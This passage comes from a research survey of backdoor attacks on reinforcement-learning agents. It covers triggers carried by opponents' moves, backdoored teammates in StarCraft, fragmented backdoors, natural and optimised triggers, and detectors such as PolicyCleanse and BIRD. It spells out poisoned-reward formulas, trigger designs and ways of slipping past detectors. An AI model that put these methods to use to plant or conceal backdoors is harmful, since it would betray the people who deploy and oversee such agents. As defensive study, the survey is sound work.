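Acting in sequence also helps the agent and its defenders. The agent sees the result of each action and can often correct a mistake, if the environment allows it and the policy chooses good actions in states it would not normally reach. Ross and colleagues designed a training method, DAgger, to meet the second condition. The learner acts, an expert supplies the right action for each state the learner reached, and the learner trains on all the examples collected so far. According to *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023), this replaces the factor of $T^2$ in the error bound with $\mu T$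 when no single mistake lowers the total reward by more than $\mu$. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* finds that such methods cannot improve on plain copying in the worst case, where mistakes are irreparable.

None of these results comes from tests on backdoored agents. A trigger that stays in view or in the agent's memory may also keep the agent from recovering the way it learned to in training.

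The design of the environment may matter too. The attack in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* had a 100% success rate in five of seven environments and a lower rate in the other two, a network-defence simulation and a highway-merging task. The paper suggests that defenders might be able to build environments that limit the impact of backdoors, but it does not identify which features made these two harder to attack. The success rate also does not measure how well the agents recovered.

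Many attacks also need the trigger to stay visible. In the earlier classifier attacks that Yang and colleagues reviewed, normal behaviour returned once the trigger was gone. They note that a trigger that has to remain in the input is easier to detect. A trigger that causes an irreversible action does not need to stay visible, because even an agent without memory cannot leave the lava.

A long episode gives a defender more to observe. Yang and colleagues propose monitoring the network's internal state and resetting it if it leaves its normal range. A lasting change, like the one in their backdoored agent, would be visible for the rest of the episode. But they warn that a clean agent might need a similar lasting change, for instance during a long U-turn out of a dead end.

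False alarms also add up over an episode. A monitor with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm at each step would interrupt 63% of clean 100-step episodes, so the defender has to set a much higher alarm threshold and will miss more attacks. Attackers can make detection harder by triggering only a few steps, as BadRL does, or by spreading the trigger over several steps. *Plan2Cleanse* says multi-step triggers made of an opponent's actions are stealthy because defenders have to recognise a subtle pattern. The monitor also has to react in time. If the action at step 10 is fatal, the defender has only the first ten steps to notice the attack.

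## Triggers carried by other agents' behaviour, 2021–2025

An attacker can rarely edit what another agent observes, but can often act where the agent will see it. Wang and colleagues give the example of someone driving near a self-driving car, who can change what its cameras record but cannot make a landmark disappear. Their 2021 attack, BackdooRL, therefore uses an opponent's actions in a two-player game as the trigger. An earlier attack on traffic control had similarly used a car's acceleration and braking as the trigger, but the controller was not competing with the car.

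The attacker supplies the policy, either by training it for hire or by offering it for download. Wang and colleagues assume the customer can spot suspicious code but cannot find a backdoor hidden in a network's parameters.

### Training an agent to lose

The attacker wants a short trigger so that nobody notices it, but the victim must make many wrong moves to lose a game. Wang and colleagues therefore give the victim an LSTM, as Yang and colleagues did, and train it to lose before its memory of the trigger fades, which happens within a few hundred steps.

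The first step is to train a policy that does nothing but lose. The attacker fixes the opponent's policy, which turns the two-player game into an ordinary single-agent problem, and trains an agent to maximise

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,(c - R_t)$$

where $R_t$ is the game's normal reward and $c$ is a negative constant. Reversing the sign of $R_t$ makes losing pay. The constant penalises every extra step: if $c$ is −0.1 and there is no discounting, a game that lasts 100 steps costs the agent 10 points and one that lasts 50 steps costs 5. Standing still would be a simpler way to lose, but it can be slow, because a motionless agent may block the opponent's path. The trained losers needed 12% to 51% fewer steps to lose than motionless agents did.

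Next, the attacker combines this policy with a normal one using a fixed rule. The combined agent plays to win until the opponent performs the trigger, then plays to lose. A customer who read the code would see this rule, so the attacker hides it by training an LSTM network to copy the agent's moves from recorded games against an opponent that sometimes performs the trigger. The recordings leave out the variable that marks the trigger, so the network has to learn to recognise the trigger from the observations. This step uses no rewards, much like fine-tuning a language-model agent on recorded examples.

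### Results in four two-player games

Wang and colleagues tested the attack on simulated bodies with two legs ("humans") or four ("ants"). In Run to Goal, two agents race past each other to opposite finish lines. In You Shall Not Pass, one agent tries to get past the other, and in Sumo, each tries to knock the other down. The trigger was the opponent standing still for a short time at the start of the game, except in Sumo, where it came about 60 steps in because the game is a tie if the agents never touch.

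| Game | Normal agent wins | Backdoored agent wins, no trigger | Backdoored agent wins, trigger | Backdoored agent loses, no trigger | Backdoored agent loses, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (ants) | 51.0% | 49.9% | 23.8% | 45.0% | 73.8% |
| Run to Goal (humans) | 47.4% | 47.1% | 9.9% | 52.2% | 20.8% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 49.5% | 49.9% | 17.0% | 50.1% | 83.0% |
| Sumo | 35.5% | 28.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% | 34.4% |

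The trigger lowered the agent's win rate by 17 to 37 percentage points. Wang and colleagues also report that losses rose by 4 to 33 points, but they rose in only three of the games. In the human race, losses fell by 31 points and 69% of games ended in a tie.

This effect is moderate, since the triggered ant still won almost a quarter of its races and the Sumo agent lost only slightly more often than before. Longer triggers did more damage. The ant won 40.9% of its races when the opponent stood still for five steps, 16.5% for 30 steps and 5.0% for 100. In You Shall Not Pass, a 30-step trigger reduced the victim's wins to zero. But most of the games that Wang and colleagues sampled lasted only 60 to 70 steps, and an opponent that stands still for half of a game is easy to notice.

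Heavier poisoning also made the attack more effective. The ant's win rate under the trigger fell from 44.2% to 26.0% as the poisoning rate, presumably the share of recorded games that contain the trigger, rose from 10% to 40%. These poisoning rates are far higher than TrojDRL's, but an attacker who produces all the training data can easily reach them.

The experiments lack the control that Kiourti and colleagues ran for TrojDRL, which tested a clean agent against the trigger. Without it, nobody can tell how much of the drop in wins comes from the backdoor. The backdoor's effect may well be larger than the measured drop, because an opponent that stands still ought to be easier to beat. It could also be smaller, because an opponent's behaviour can make even an untampered agent fail. In adversarial-policy attacks, an opponent learns such behaviour, and *SUB-PLAY* (2024), which develops these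 attacks for agents with a limited view, cites successes against agents of superhuman strength.

Wang and colleagues also tried to remove the backdoor by training the victims further on 1,000 normal games. The victims' win rate when the trigger appeared rose from 23.8% to 39.0% in the ant race, from 17.0% to 23.8% in You Shall Not Pass and from 10.9% to 22.5% in Sumo, but fell from 9.9% to 5.0% in the humanoid race. Another 500 rounds of training changed the rates by less than a percentage point. The researchers suggest that normal games strengthen the winning behaviour but seldom contain the trigger, so the agent doesn't unlearn the losing behaviour. They conclude that fine-tuning works only "in a extremely limited sense", which is a little harsh, since it recovered more than half of the lost wins in two games. PolicyCleanse, a later defence, was designed for competitive agents like these.

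### One backdoored member of a team

In cooperative reinforcement learning, several agents work for a shared reward. They usually train together with access to the full state of the world, but once deployed, each one acts on its own observations and its memory of earlier ones. In VDN, a common training method, the value of the team's joint action is the sum of the values that each agent assigns to its own action:

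$$Q_{tot} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i$$

QMIX replaces the sum with a learned function that never decreases when one agent's value increases. Under both methods, the agents learn to coordinate with teammates that are also trying to do well.

MARNet, the first backdoor attack on such teams, planted the backdoor in every agent. According to Yu and colleagues, who developed BehaviorGuard, One4All altered the observations or rewards of only one agent. The trigger was a certain distance, at which the agent took a fixed action that made the team fail.

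Yu, Yan and Liu (2024), in *A Spatiotemporal Stealthy Backdoor Attack against Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also backdoored one agent, but trained it to mislead its teammates. They used a StarCraft task in which eight marines fight units controlled by the computer. Starting from a fully trained team, they retrained one marine and left the other seven unchanged. The trigger was a short sequence of back-and-forth movements by an enemy unit at particular distances from the backdoored marine. They put the trigger into 5% of training episodes, and for the next 20 steps replaced the marine's reward with

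$$r_t = (1-\lambda)\,(R_{max}+R_{min}-R_t) + \lambda\, r_t^{I}$$

The first part inverts the team's reward. If rewards range from 0 to 20, a step that would have earned 18 now earns 2. The second part, $r_t^I$, counts how many teammates change their next action because of what the marine did. To compute it, the attacker lets the marine make its normal move, records what the teammates do next, rewinds the simulator, plays the marine's new move and compares the teammates' responses. The attacker needs a simulator that can be rewound, but only during training.

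Yu, Yan and Liu report attack success rates of 91.6% for VDN and 90.7% for QMIX, measured as the relative fall in win rate from that of a clean team. A clean VDN team won 95.6% of its games, so the triggered team won about 8%. Without the trigger, the backdoored team's win rate was about 4% lower than a clean team's.

Most of the drop in win rate came from the reversed reward. With that part alone ($\lambda = 0$), the win rate still fell by 79.1% for VDN and 69.0% for QMIX. With only the reward for changing teammates' actions, it fell by 13.2% and 11.2%. A changed action is not necessarily worse, so this reward alone does little to train a marine to make its team lose.

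*BLAST* (Fang, Yan and colleagues, 2025; journal version 2026) extended this attack by replacing the reversed reward with a more specific goal. The attacker first records many games, finds the step with the lowest team reward, and saves what each agent observed immediately afterwards. During the attack, the backdoored agent earns more reward the closer its teammates' observations come to the saved ones. On the eight-marine map with VDN, this version lowered the win rate by 96.7%, about five points more than the earlier one.

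The tests of BLAST used teams of eight, three and five units, and added MAPPO, a method that trains separate policies with a shared critic. The table gives the teams' win rates.

| Team | Method | Clean team | One agent backdoored, no trigger | One agent backdoored, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight units | VDN | 95.6% | 93.7% | 3.1% |
| Eight units | QMIX | 96.8% | 93.5% | 4.6% |
| Eight units | MAPPO | 97.5% | 91.6% | 18.4% |
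| Three units | VDN | 97.4% | 95.5% | 0% |
| Three units | QMIX | 98.3% | 95.2% | 0% |
| Three units | MAPPO | 97.5% | 94.1% | 13.2% |
| Five units | VDN | 95.1% | 93.6% | 4.3% |
| Five units | QMIX | 95.9% | 92.8% | 1.9% |
| Five units | MAPPO | 97.9% | 90.8% | 16.7% |

Recordings of the games suggest how one agent can do this. A clean team concentrates its fire and kills the enemies one at a time. After the trigger, the backdoored agent left the fight but stayed within sight of its teammates. Some of them moved to worse positions or stopped shooting, and the enemy killed the rest.

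It is less clear how much of the damage comes from misleading the teammates and how much from losing one fighter, because neither study compared the backdoored agent with one that just stops fighting. On the three-unit map, where one agent is a third of the team, the trigger lowered the team's reward by 70% to 89%, compared with 41% to 51% on the other two maps. This suggests that the missing fighter accounts for part of the damage.

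The attacker also needs an enemy unit that is already at the right distance from the backdoored agent. In each game meant to contain the trigger, the researchers looked for such a unit, then took over its controls. They do not report how often they found one.

Fang and colleagues ran a second test in Pursuit, a game in which eight agents try to surround ten fleeing ones. The trigger was the movement of one of the fleeing agents. The other pursuers earned less during the attack, and most did not recover quickly afterwards because they had moved to bad positions. Pursuers can move back, so the harm is easier to repair than in StarCraft, where dead marines cannot return to the fight.

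An agent backdoored with BLAST starts to misbehave only after the trigger is complete. BIRD, a detector for reinforcement-learning agents, looks for an unusual fall in reward while a suspected trigger is present. It detected two of Fang and colleagues' nine backdoored models, and they attribute this poor result to the delayed misbehaviour.

### Opponents and teammates compared

BackdooRL lowered win rates by 17 to 37 percentage points and BLAST by up to 98, but they started from different baselines. Two evenly matched players each win at most about half of their games, while the StarCraft teams that BLAST attacked won nearly all of theirs. As a share of a normal agent's win rate, the measure the StarCraft researchers use, the falls range from 53% to 79% for BackdooRL and from 81% to 100% for BLAST. BLAST still does more damage by this measure, but the gap is much narrower.

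In competitive settings, an attacker can easily deliver the trigger through an opponent's behaviour. An opponent is naturally in view, chooses its own moves and benefits directly when the victim loses. However, the victim does not depend on the opponent's help, so the attacker has to make the victim itself play badly.

One compromised agent can do harm through its teammates, even though the attacker never alters their policies. The teammates learned to work with competent partners and may have no good response to one that misleads them. The attack is more complicated to carry out, because it requires getting a tampered policy into the team and controlling an enemy or another moving object near the right agent at the right time.

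### When agents see only part of the scene

A trigger has no effect if no other agent sees it. An opponent in a small arena is usually visible, but in many cooperative tasks an agent sees only what is nearby. If a teammate sees the attacker's agent half of the time, independently at each step, it sees all of a five-step trigger only about 3% of the time. Visibility usually lasts for several steps in a row, which improves the odds, but the attacker still has to time the trigger well.

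*Backdoor Attacks on Multiagent Collaborative Systems* (Chen, Qiu and Zhang, 2022) describes an attack in which one hostile agent in a group activates backdoors in the others through its own actions. The attacker first measures how much each possible trigger action changes what the other agents observe. The attacker then uses these measurements as extra rewards to train a "trigger policy", which determines when and how the hostile agent acts so that a few actions have a large effect. Finally, the attacker trains the other agents to misbehave when they receive the altered observations. A journal version was published as *Action-Perturbation Backdoor Attacks on Partially Observable Multiagent Systems* (2026).

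This reverses the arrangement in BLAST, where one agent has the backdoor and its teammates are clean. Fang and colleagues object that the hostile agent has to carry an additional network, the trigger policy, after deployment. This is a drawback if somebody inspects the agent. But a learned policy can adapt to the other agents' positions, whereas BLAST's fixed sequence of movements only works from certain positions.

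When agents can observe only part of their environment, designers often give them a recurrent memory to compensate. Fang and colleagues point out that this memory also helps attackers, because it makes multi-step triggers possible.

### Backdoors split between several agents

In decentralised reinforcement learning, each agent trains in its own copy of the environment and then shares its policy with the others. Every agent combines the shared policies by averaging their action probabilities:

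$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\pi_i(a \mid s)$$

In decentralized reinforcement learning, a malicious participant can share a backdoored policy, but others may notice that it differs from theirs and reject it. Gao, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee*, proposed splitting the backdoor among several attackers. Their method, Co-Trojan, divides the trigger into fragments that affect different features of the observation. Each attacker trains a policy that responds to one fragment, and the complete backdoor forms when an honest agent averages the policies.

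In one illustration of the idea, an obstacle blocks the shortest path through a maze. One attacker learns from a maze with the left half of the obstacle and another from a maze with the right half. Neither half blocks the path completely, so both attackers' policies look almost normal. An honest agent that learns from both takes the longer path, although its own maze has no obstacle. This shows that fragments can combine, but the result is not a backdoor in the usual sense, because the agent takes the wrong path without any trigger.

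The promised guarantee is a bound on the difference between the intended backdoor and the one that averaging produces. If $f$ is the whole trigger, $f_i$ the fragment given to attacker $i$, and $f$ the average of the fragments, then

$$\left\| \pi(s+f) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\pi(s+f_i) \right\| \le 2LB$$

Here $B$ limits the average size of a triggered observation, and $L$ limits how fast the action probabilities can change as the observation changes.

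This bound is too loose to guarantee much. The absolute differences between two sets of action probabilities, summed over all actions, can total at most 2. A trigger that switches the agent completely from one action to another produces a total of exactly 2, so $L$ times the size of the trigger must be at least 2. If neither normal nor triggered observations are larger than $B$, the trigger cannot be larger than $2B$, so $2LB$ is also at least 2. Any policy satisfies a bound of 2 or more, whether or not it has a backdoor.

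The theorem also covers only averages in which every policy contains a fragment. Policies from honest participants would dilute the fragments. If three of ten shared policies always take the target action under the trigger and the other seven never do, the averaged policy takes it 30% of the time. An agent that always picks its most probable action might then never take the target action.

In Breakout and Seaquest, Co-Trojan's agents scored much lower with the trigger than without it, and their learning curves resembled TrojDRL's. The main advantage Gao and colleagues claim is that fragments are harder to detect, but they did not run a detector on them.

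Research on classifiers suggests that several attackers may not help each other. In *Backdoors Stuck At The Frontdoor*, attackers who poisoned the same model at the same time had a low collective success rate across a wide range of set-ups. Co-Trojan's attackers divide up a single backdoor in advance, which may avoid some of this interference. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) have since applied the idea of a distributed backdoor to teams of language-model agents in *Collaborative Shadows*.

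## Triggers that look like ordinary observations, 2021–2026

Most agents have no opponent whose moves could serve as a trigger. An attacker who uses a patch of pixels instead has to intercept the input, as in Breakout, or reproduce the patch physically. Ashcraft and colleagues give the example of a digit classifier triggered by a pattern of up to five pixels, which nobody could reproduce by hand on paper. A sticker on a road sign is more practical, but how it looks to the network changes with the viewing angle, lighting and camera.

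Researchers have since built triggers from ordinary objects and sequences of ordinary inputs, which an attacker can arrange from outside the system. Others have optimised the trigger, which makes the backdoor more effective, but the attacker usually still has to edit the input.

### Triggers made of ordinary objects

*Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (Ashcraft and Karra, 2021) defines an in-distribution trigger as a pattern in observations that the environment can produce, however rarely. The grey square in Breakout does not qualify, because the game cannot produce it. If a Breakout agent received the ball's speed, direction and position as numbers, a particular combination of the three could qualify, because it could occur in play.

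Ashcraft and Karra treat the normal behaviour and the attacker's behaviour as two tasks that one network has to learn. In their experiments, the attacker supplies a poisoned environment and does not intercept observations.

The first example adds a line of three lava squares to the grid world with the lava river. The trigger is present when this line and the river form a cross or a T. Once the agent has seen the shape, it earns a reward only by stepping into one of the trigger's lava squares. After 40 million frames of training, the agent reached the goal in 97 of 100 episodes without the trigger and stepped into the trigger's lava in 94 of 100 episodes with it.

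In a second example, four agents have to surround a fleeing one. Ashcraft and Karra retrained one pursuer to seek positions one step short of surrounding the target, and penalised it for completing the encirclement. The pursuer learned to do this, but the trigger is a poor choice for a hidden backdoor because the team has to pass through the trigger position to succeed. The owner would probably notice the failures in ordinary tests.

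### Four environments for testing natural triggers

The 2025 study by Ashcraft and colleagues, from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and NIST, covers four environments. In the three grid environments, the agents trained in parallel on eight clean and two poisoned copies of the environment. The table gives success rates. When the trigger is present, success means carrying out the attacker's task.

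| Environment | Trigger | Attacker's task | Backdoored agents, no trigger | Backdoored agents, trigger | Clean agents, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaWorld | All input numbers shifted or multiplied | Enter any lava | 98–99% | 98% | Not reported |
| Randomized LavaWorld | Cross of five lava squares | Enter the cross | 100% | 93% | 23–25% |
| Colorful Memory | Pattern of wall colours | Choose the wrong object | 100% | 100% | 2–5% |
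| Modified Safety Gymnasium | Two blocks at set positions around the agent | Drive to the hazard | 98% | 98% | 3–4% |

The trigger in LavaWorld, the grid world from the start of this report, is out of distribution. It multiplies every number in the observation by 15, which no arrangement of lava and walls could produce, so the attacker has to intercept the input.

Randomized LavaWorld scatters ten lava squares over an 11-by-11 grid, so a few of them can form a cross by chance. The agents first trained on a smaller clean grid with five lava squares. During poisoned training, the researchers placed the cross in or near the agent's view so the agent would always see it.

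In Colorful Memory, the agent sees a ball or a key in its starting room, walks down a corridor and has to choose the matching object at the far end. The walls change colour at random each episode. The trigger is a fixed colouring of three squares in the starting room, nine squares at the far end, or both. A trigger in the starting room tests the agent's memory, because the agent has to act on it after the walk. Early versions of the backdoor often activated on colourings that only resembled the trigger, so the researchers filled four of the eight clean copies with these near-misses and rewarded the agent for behaving normally there.

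In a modified version of Safety Gymnasium, a continuous-control environment, a three-wheeled robot has to reach a green circle and avoid a red one while blocks wander around it. The trigger is two blocks that stay at fixed angles and a fixed distance from the robot. The poisoned reward swaps the roles of the two circles.

Blocks that wander at random may briefly pass through the trigger's positions, but they would hardly ever follow the robot in formation. Ashcraft and colleagues concede that the sequence is almost certainly out of distribution, but they argue that this doesn't matter for their agents, which have no memory and respond to one observation at a time. The same trigger might be quite unnatural for an agent with memory.

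### Are natural triggers harder to learn?

Ashcraft and colleagues calculated the success rates for the three grid environments using only agents that had learned both tasks. To find out how often training works, they tested a wider range of triggers and settings and counted the agents that reached 95% success.

| Environment | Clean agents, normal task | Backdoored agents, normal task | Backdoored agents, attacker's task |
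|---|---|---|---|
| LavaWorld | 92.2% | 93.1% | 53.8% |
| Randomized LavaWorld | 100% | 83.9% | 13.4% |
| Colorful Memory | 50.0% | 86.1% | 67.2% |
| Modified Safety Gymnasium | 100% | 100% | 99.6% |

They conclude that in-distribution triggers can be harder to learn. The Randomized LavaWorld results support this, as only 99 of 741 backdoored agents learned the attacker's task. But agents did better in the other two environments with in-distribution triggers than in LavaWorld, whose trigger is artificial. The environments also differ in much more than their triggers. In LavaWorld, for instance, any lava square satisfies the attacker's goal, while in Randomized LavaWorld the agent has to find the cross. A fair test would use both kinds of trigger in the same task.

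The 95% threshold also makes Randomized LavaWorld look worse. Even the agents selected for the first table averaged only 93% with the trigger, so many of them would count as failures under this threshold.

For an attacker who supplies finished models, a low yield mostly means more training runs. At 13.4%, the attacker needs seven or eight runs on average to get one working backdoor, and can discard the rest. The damage to normal behaviour is a slightly bigger concern. In Randomized LavaWorld, all of the clean agents learned the normal task, but 16% of the backdoored ones did not.

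### Triggers spread over several observations

*A Temporal-Pattern Backdoor Attack to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) puts the trigger in the relationship between successive observations. The agent assigns incoming jobs to ten virtual machines in a cloud data centre and earns more reward the sooner each job finishes relative to its size. An attacker can deliver the trigger by submitting jobs as an ordinary customer.

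A simple trigger of this kind might require the first job to exceed the second by less than 20 units and the third to exceed the second by more than 10. Jobs of 200, 190 and 205 units meet both conditions, while jobs of 200, 190 and 195 meet only the first. A job of 205 units is ordinary and looks the same whether or not the right jobs came before it. A policy without memory would treat it the same way in both cases, and a detector that inspects one observation at a time could not detect the trigger.

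The agent therefore needs an LSTM. It has to remember the previous three to five jobs in order to recognise the trigger, and then keep track of how long the attack has lasted. During training, the attacker changes the job data at random points to fit the pattern. When the pattern is complete, the attacker replaces each reward $r$, which lies between 0 and 1, with

$$\tilde{r}_t = 1 - r_t$$

for a set number of steps. An assignment that would have earned 0.9 now earns 0.1. After that, normal rewards resume, so the agent learns to return to good scheduling. Yu and colleagues chose this limit because a permanent change in behaviour, as in Yang and colleagues' grid agent, would be easier to notice.

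Yu and colleagues tested four triggers, which covered four to six jobs and set off attacks of three to seven steps. On average, the backdoored scheduler kept 97.8% of a normal scheduler's performance, and the attack succeeded 97.5% of the time. An attack counted as successful if performance dropped at all after a trigger, so a slight delay counted as much as a severe one. The hardest trigger to learn contained an if-then condition. It succeeded 91% of the time under the lightest workload, and a larger memory network made it easier to learn. Yu and colleagues do not report their poisoning rate.

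The damage also depended on how many jobs were already waiting. Response times soon recovered after a single attack, but a second attack shortly after did more harm because the scheduler had not yet cleared the backlog.

These triggers are less ordinary than they look. Three of the four require a difference of at least 80 between two nearby jobs. Job sizes in the simulation have a standard deviation of 20 units, so if the conditions apply to job sizes, as they seem to, a given pair differs by that much in the required direction only about once in 400 times. Each job would look normal on its own, but a provider who monitored the differences might notice something unusual. On a busy service, other customers' jobs could also arrive mid-sequence and break the trigger.

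### Choosing the trigger by optimisation

The attacks above use triggers that a person designed. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TooBadRL*, choose the trigger by computation, for agents that receive a list of numbers such as positions and speeds. The attack has three stages:

1. The agent trains normally until its performance levels off. The attacker compares recent test scores with earlier ones, and starts poisoning when a statistical test no longer finds an improvement.
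2. The attacker estimates how much each number in the observation influences the policy, and picks the most influential one.
3. The attacker searches for the value of that number that most favours the target action.

The second stage uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among the members of a team. The attacker replaces different combinations of numbers with their averages and records how the policy's output changes. A number's Shapley value is its average contribution across these combinations. In the third stage, if $p$ is the chosen position in the list and $s$ a typical state, the attacker solves

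$$v^* = \arg\max_{v\,\in\,[v_{min},\,v_{max}]} \pi\left(a^\dagger \mid s[p \leftarrow v]\right)$$

where $s[p \leftarrow v]$ is the state with $v$ written into position $p$. For continuous actions, the attacker minimises the distance between the agent's action and the target. The attacker then plants the backdoor much as in TrojDRL's strong attack.

Li and colleagues compared TooBadRL with five other attacks on nine control tasks. The table shows some of the results for PPO, a common training algorithm. Attack success is the share of triggered states in which the agent took the target action. Normal performance is the agent's score on a scale from the worst score observed to the best.

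| Task | TooBadRL: success | TooBadRL: normal | TrojDRL: success | TrojDRL: normal | In-distribution trigger: success | In-distribution trigger: normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 94.8% | 94.4% | 51.4% | 100% | 49.9% | 100% |
| LunarLander | 86.6% | 94.5% | 34.0% | 99.0% | 80.7% | 60.0% |
| BipedalWalker | 94.8% | 89.4% | 69.0% | 96.8% | 0.03% | 100% |
| Hopper | 98.3% | 94.1% | 98.7% | 60.6% | 1.8% | 94.2% |
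| Reacher | 91.8% | 86.4% | 92.7% | 86.2% | 19.4% | 90.3% |

Across all nine tasks, the average success rate with PPO was 94% for TooBadRL, 77% for TrojDRL's fixed trigger and 42% for Ashcraft and Karra's method. The last figure may understate how well natural triggers work, because Ashcraft and Karra reward a whole alternative strategy, such as walking into lava, whereas this test counts single actions that match a target.

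The trigger accounts for only part of the gain over TrojDRL, since UNIDOOR, which adapts its rewards during training but uses a simple trigger, averaged 84%. A separate test on four tasks better isolates the effect of the trigger's value. The combined score for attack success and normal performance was at least 0.97 out of 1 with the optimised value, 0.71 to 0.90 with the midpoint of the observed range, and below 0.3 with a random value. The absolute figures need some caution because the combined score for Acrobot is 0.999 in this test but 0.946 in the main comparison, and the paper's introduction presents some of these combined scores as attack success rates.

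Timing matters as well. When poisoning began at the start of training on Hopper, a one-legged robot, normal performance stayed near zero throughout.

TooBadRL leaves the delivery problem unsolved. The trigger value lies within the normal range, but the attacker still has to overwrite a number on its way to the network, and the altered observation may combine a position and speed that the robot could never reach together. The trigger search also resembles the search for an adversarial example, because its goal is an input that already pushes the policy towards the target action. Measuring how much the poisoning adds would require showing the same trigger to a clean agent, as Kiourti and colleagues did.

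Li and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse found none of their triggers in four tasks. This is weak evidence that the triggers are hard to detect, because three of those tasks have continuous actions and Neural Cleanse was designed to search through a list of labels. A filter that projects observations onto a learned subspace reduced the combined score by less than 6%.

SpecDRL, the attack in *Toward Subspace-Perturbed Trajectory-Aware Backdoor Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), hides the trigger in the directions of the state space to which the agent is least sensitive. A clean agent should hardly react to such a change, so a backdoored agent's response to the trigger has to come from the poisoning.

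To choose the time steps to poison, SpecDRL uses the return still to come and the temporal-difference error:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

This error measures how much better or worse a step turned out than the critic predicted. SpecDRL also adjusts the poisoned rewards to keep the value estimates consistent with one another within a small tolerance, which limits the change in total return. TrojDRL uses fixed rewards of +1 and −1, which do not limit this change.

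In tests on 12 Atari games, SpecDRL had a success rate near 100% and preserved normal performance. TrojDRL's grey square had already reached 99 to 100% on Atari, so SpecDRL's main advantages are a less visible trigger and a backdoor that the agent learns faster.

### Activation, learning and accidental firing

A natural trigger has to be rare in ordinary use but easy to arrange on purpose. In Colorful Memory, how rare a trigger is depends heavily on the size of the pattern. With six colours, the three squares in the starting room have $6^3 = 216$ possible colourings, and the nine squares at the far end have $6^9$, or about ten million. An owner who tests the agent in 500 random episodes has a 90% chance of seeing the three-square trigger at least once, and almost no chance of seeing the nine-square one.

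A tester can meet the trigger without noticing it, because one failure in 216 episodes lowers the success rate by less than half a percentage point, which is easy to mistake for ordinary error. The backdoor is much more likely to be noticed if the agent has learned the trigger imprecisely. If it also responded to colourings with one wrong square, it would activate on 16 of the 216 patterns, or 7% of ordinary episodes, which is why training on near-misses is so useful to the attacker.

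Ashcraft and colleagues point out that an attacker who only wants the agent to fail at some point can let the trigger appear by chance. An attacker who needs to choose the moment would prefer a larger pattern, but then has to control more of the scene. Painting nine wall squares is simple enough, but keeping two moving blocks in position around a robot is much harder. The researchers managed it only by taking over the blocks' movements in the simulator.

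## Finding and removing a backdoor in a trained policy, 2022–2026

The buyer of a finished policy usually has no training data and doesn't know what trigger to look for. Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal a rare trigger. The buyer can instead use trigger inversion, which searches for an input that makes the agent misbehave, or weight analysis, which examines the network's parameters for statistical signs of tampering. Neural Cleanse uses trigger inversion, but it can't find a trigger that consists of a sequence of moves by an opponent.

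### Training an opponent to find the trigger

*PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents a detector for agents backdoored with BackdooRL. The defender plays against the suspect agent and observes its rewards, but does not need its parameters.

Such an agent does not fail immediately after the trigger. Guo and colleagues found that it keeps losing reward even if the opponent then stands still, but that the loss becomes clear only after about 40 steps. The search therefore includes a waiting period:

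1. The defender freezes the suspect agent and trains a new opponent against it. For the first 10 steps of each game (40 for the four-legged ants), the opponent moves freely and earns the negative of the suspect's reward.
2. The opponent stops acting, and the defender adds up the suspect's losses over the next 50 steps.
3. If the losses are abnormal, the opponent receives a large bonus for its earlier moves. Otherwise, it receives an equally large penalty.
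4. The opponent keeps training until it finds moves that reliably earn the bonus, or the defender gives up.

For the two-legged agents, falling over counts as abnormal. For the ants, the defender first records the losses in 500 games against an inactive opponent and sets the threshold at

$$T = \mathrm{median} + 4 \times 1.4826 \times \mathrm{MAD}$$

where MAD is the median distance from the median. If the median loss is 10 points and the MAD is 2, the threshold is about 22.

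Guo and colleagues tested 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents for each combination of agent type and game, and classified all of them correctly. A single search for a trigger often fails because the agent's reaction depends on the starting conditions, so the defender repeats the search from different random starts. The search found a trigger from at least 11.6% of starts for the ant agents and 36.6% for the two-legged agents, and never found one for a clean agent.

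In a separate test, three starts were enough to catch every backdoored agent. This is hard to reconcile with the 11.6% figure, because at that rate three independent starts would catch a backdoored agent only 31% of the time. The low figure may come from harder variants, in which the triggered agent stands still or moves at random instead of trying to lose.

The absence of false alarms is also weaker evidence than it looks. Every backdoored agent had an LSTM, but in three of the four games the clean agents had no memory, so they could not stay in a losing mode after the opponent stopped. Sumo was the only game where the clean agents had memory, and its backdoored agents were easy to catch because almost any unusual move could make them fail.

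To remove the backdoor, the defender records games in which the recovered moves make the agent fail, and replaces the agent's bad actions with ones that earn the highest return from that point. The defender then trains the agent to copy a mix of these corrected games and normal ones. The recovered moves don't have to look like the real trigger, as long as they set off the same behaviour. The repaired agents had win rates at least 3% higher than agents fine-tuned by Wang and colleagues' method.

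An attacker who knows about this detector can train the agent to lose more slowly. Guo and colleagues tried this and evaded detection in all four games. But the evasive agents took 14% to 59% more steps to fail, and the attack became at least 19.6% less effective. In three games, the trigger did little more harm than ordinary play. The detector therefore makes this attack much less useful, even when it misses the backdoor.

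### Searching with the agent's own value estimates

*BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) is a method for finding and removing backdoors triggered by patches as well as by opponents' moves. It requires the policy, its value network and a clean environment for testing them.

An attacker who rewards the agent in triggered states also teaches its value network that those states are good, as in TrojDRL's untargeted attack. BIRD therefore searches for a change $\Delta$ to the observation that makes the agent's own estimate of its return as high as possible:

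$$\max_{\Delta}\;\mathbb{E}_s\left[Q^{\pi}(s+\Delta,\ \pi(s+\Delta))\right] - \lambda_1\lVert\Delta\rVert_1 - \lambda_2 R_2(\Delta)$$

The first penalty favours small changes. The second, $R_2$, grows when neighbouring pixels change by different amounts, so it favours solid patches over scattered dots.

A high estimate alone does not reveal a backdoor, because the change might actually help a clean agent. The defender therefore plays the game with and without $\Delta$ and compares the real rewards:

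$$\phi = \frac{\bar\eta(\pi,\Delta) - \bar\eta(\pi)}{\eta_{max}}$$

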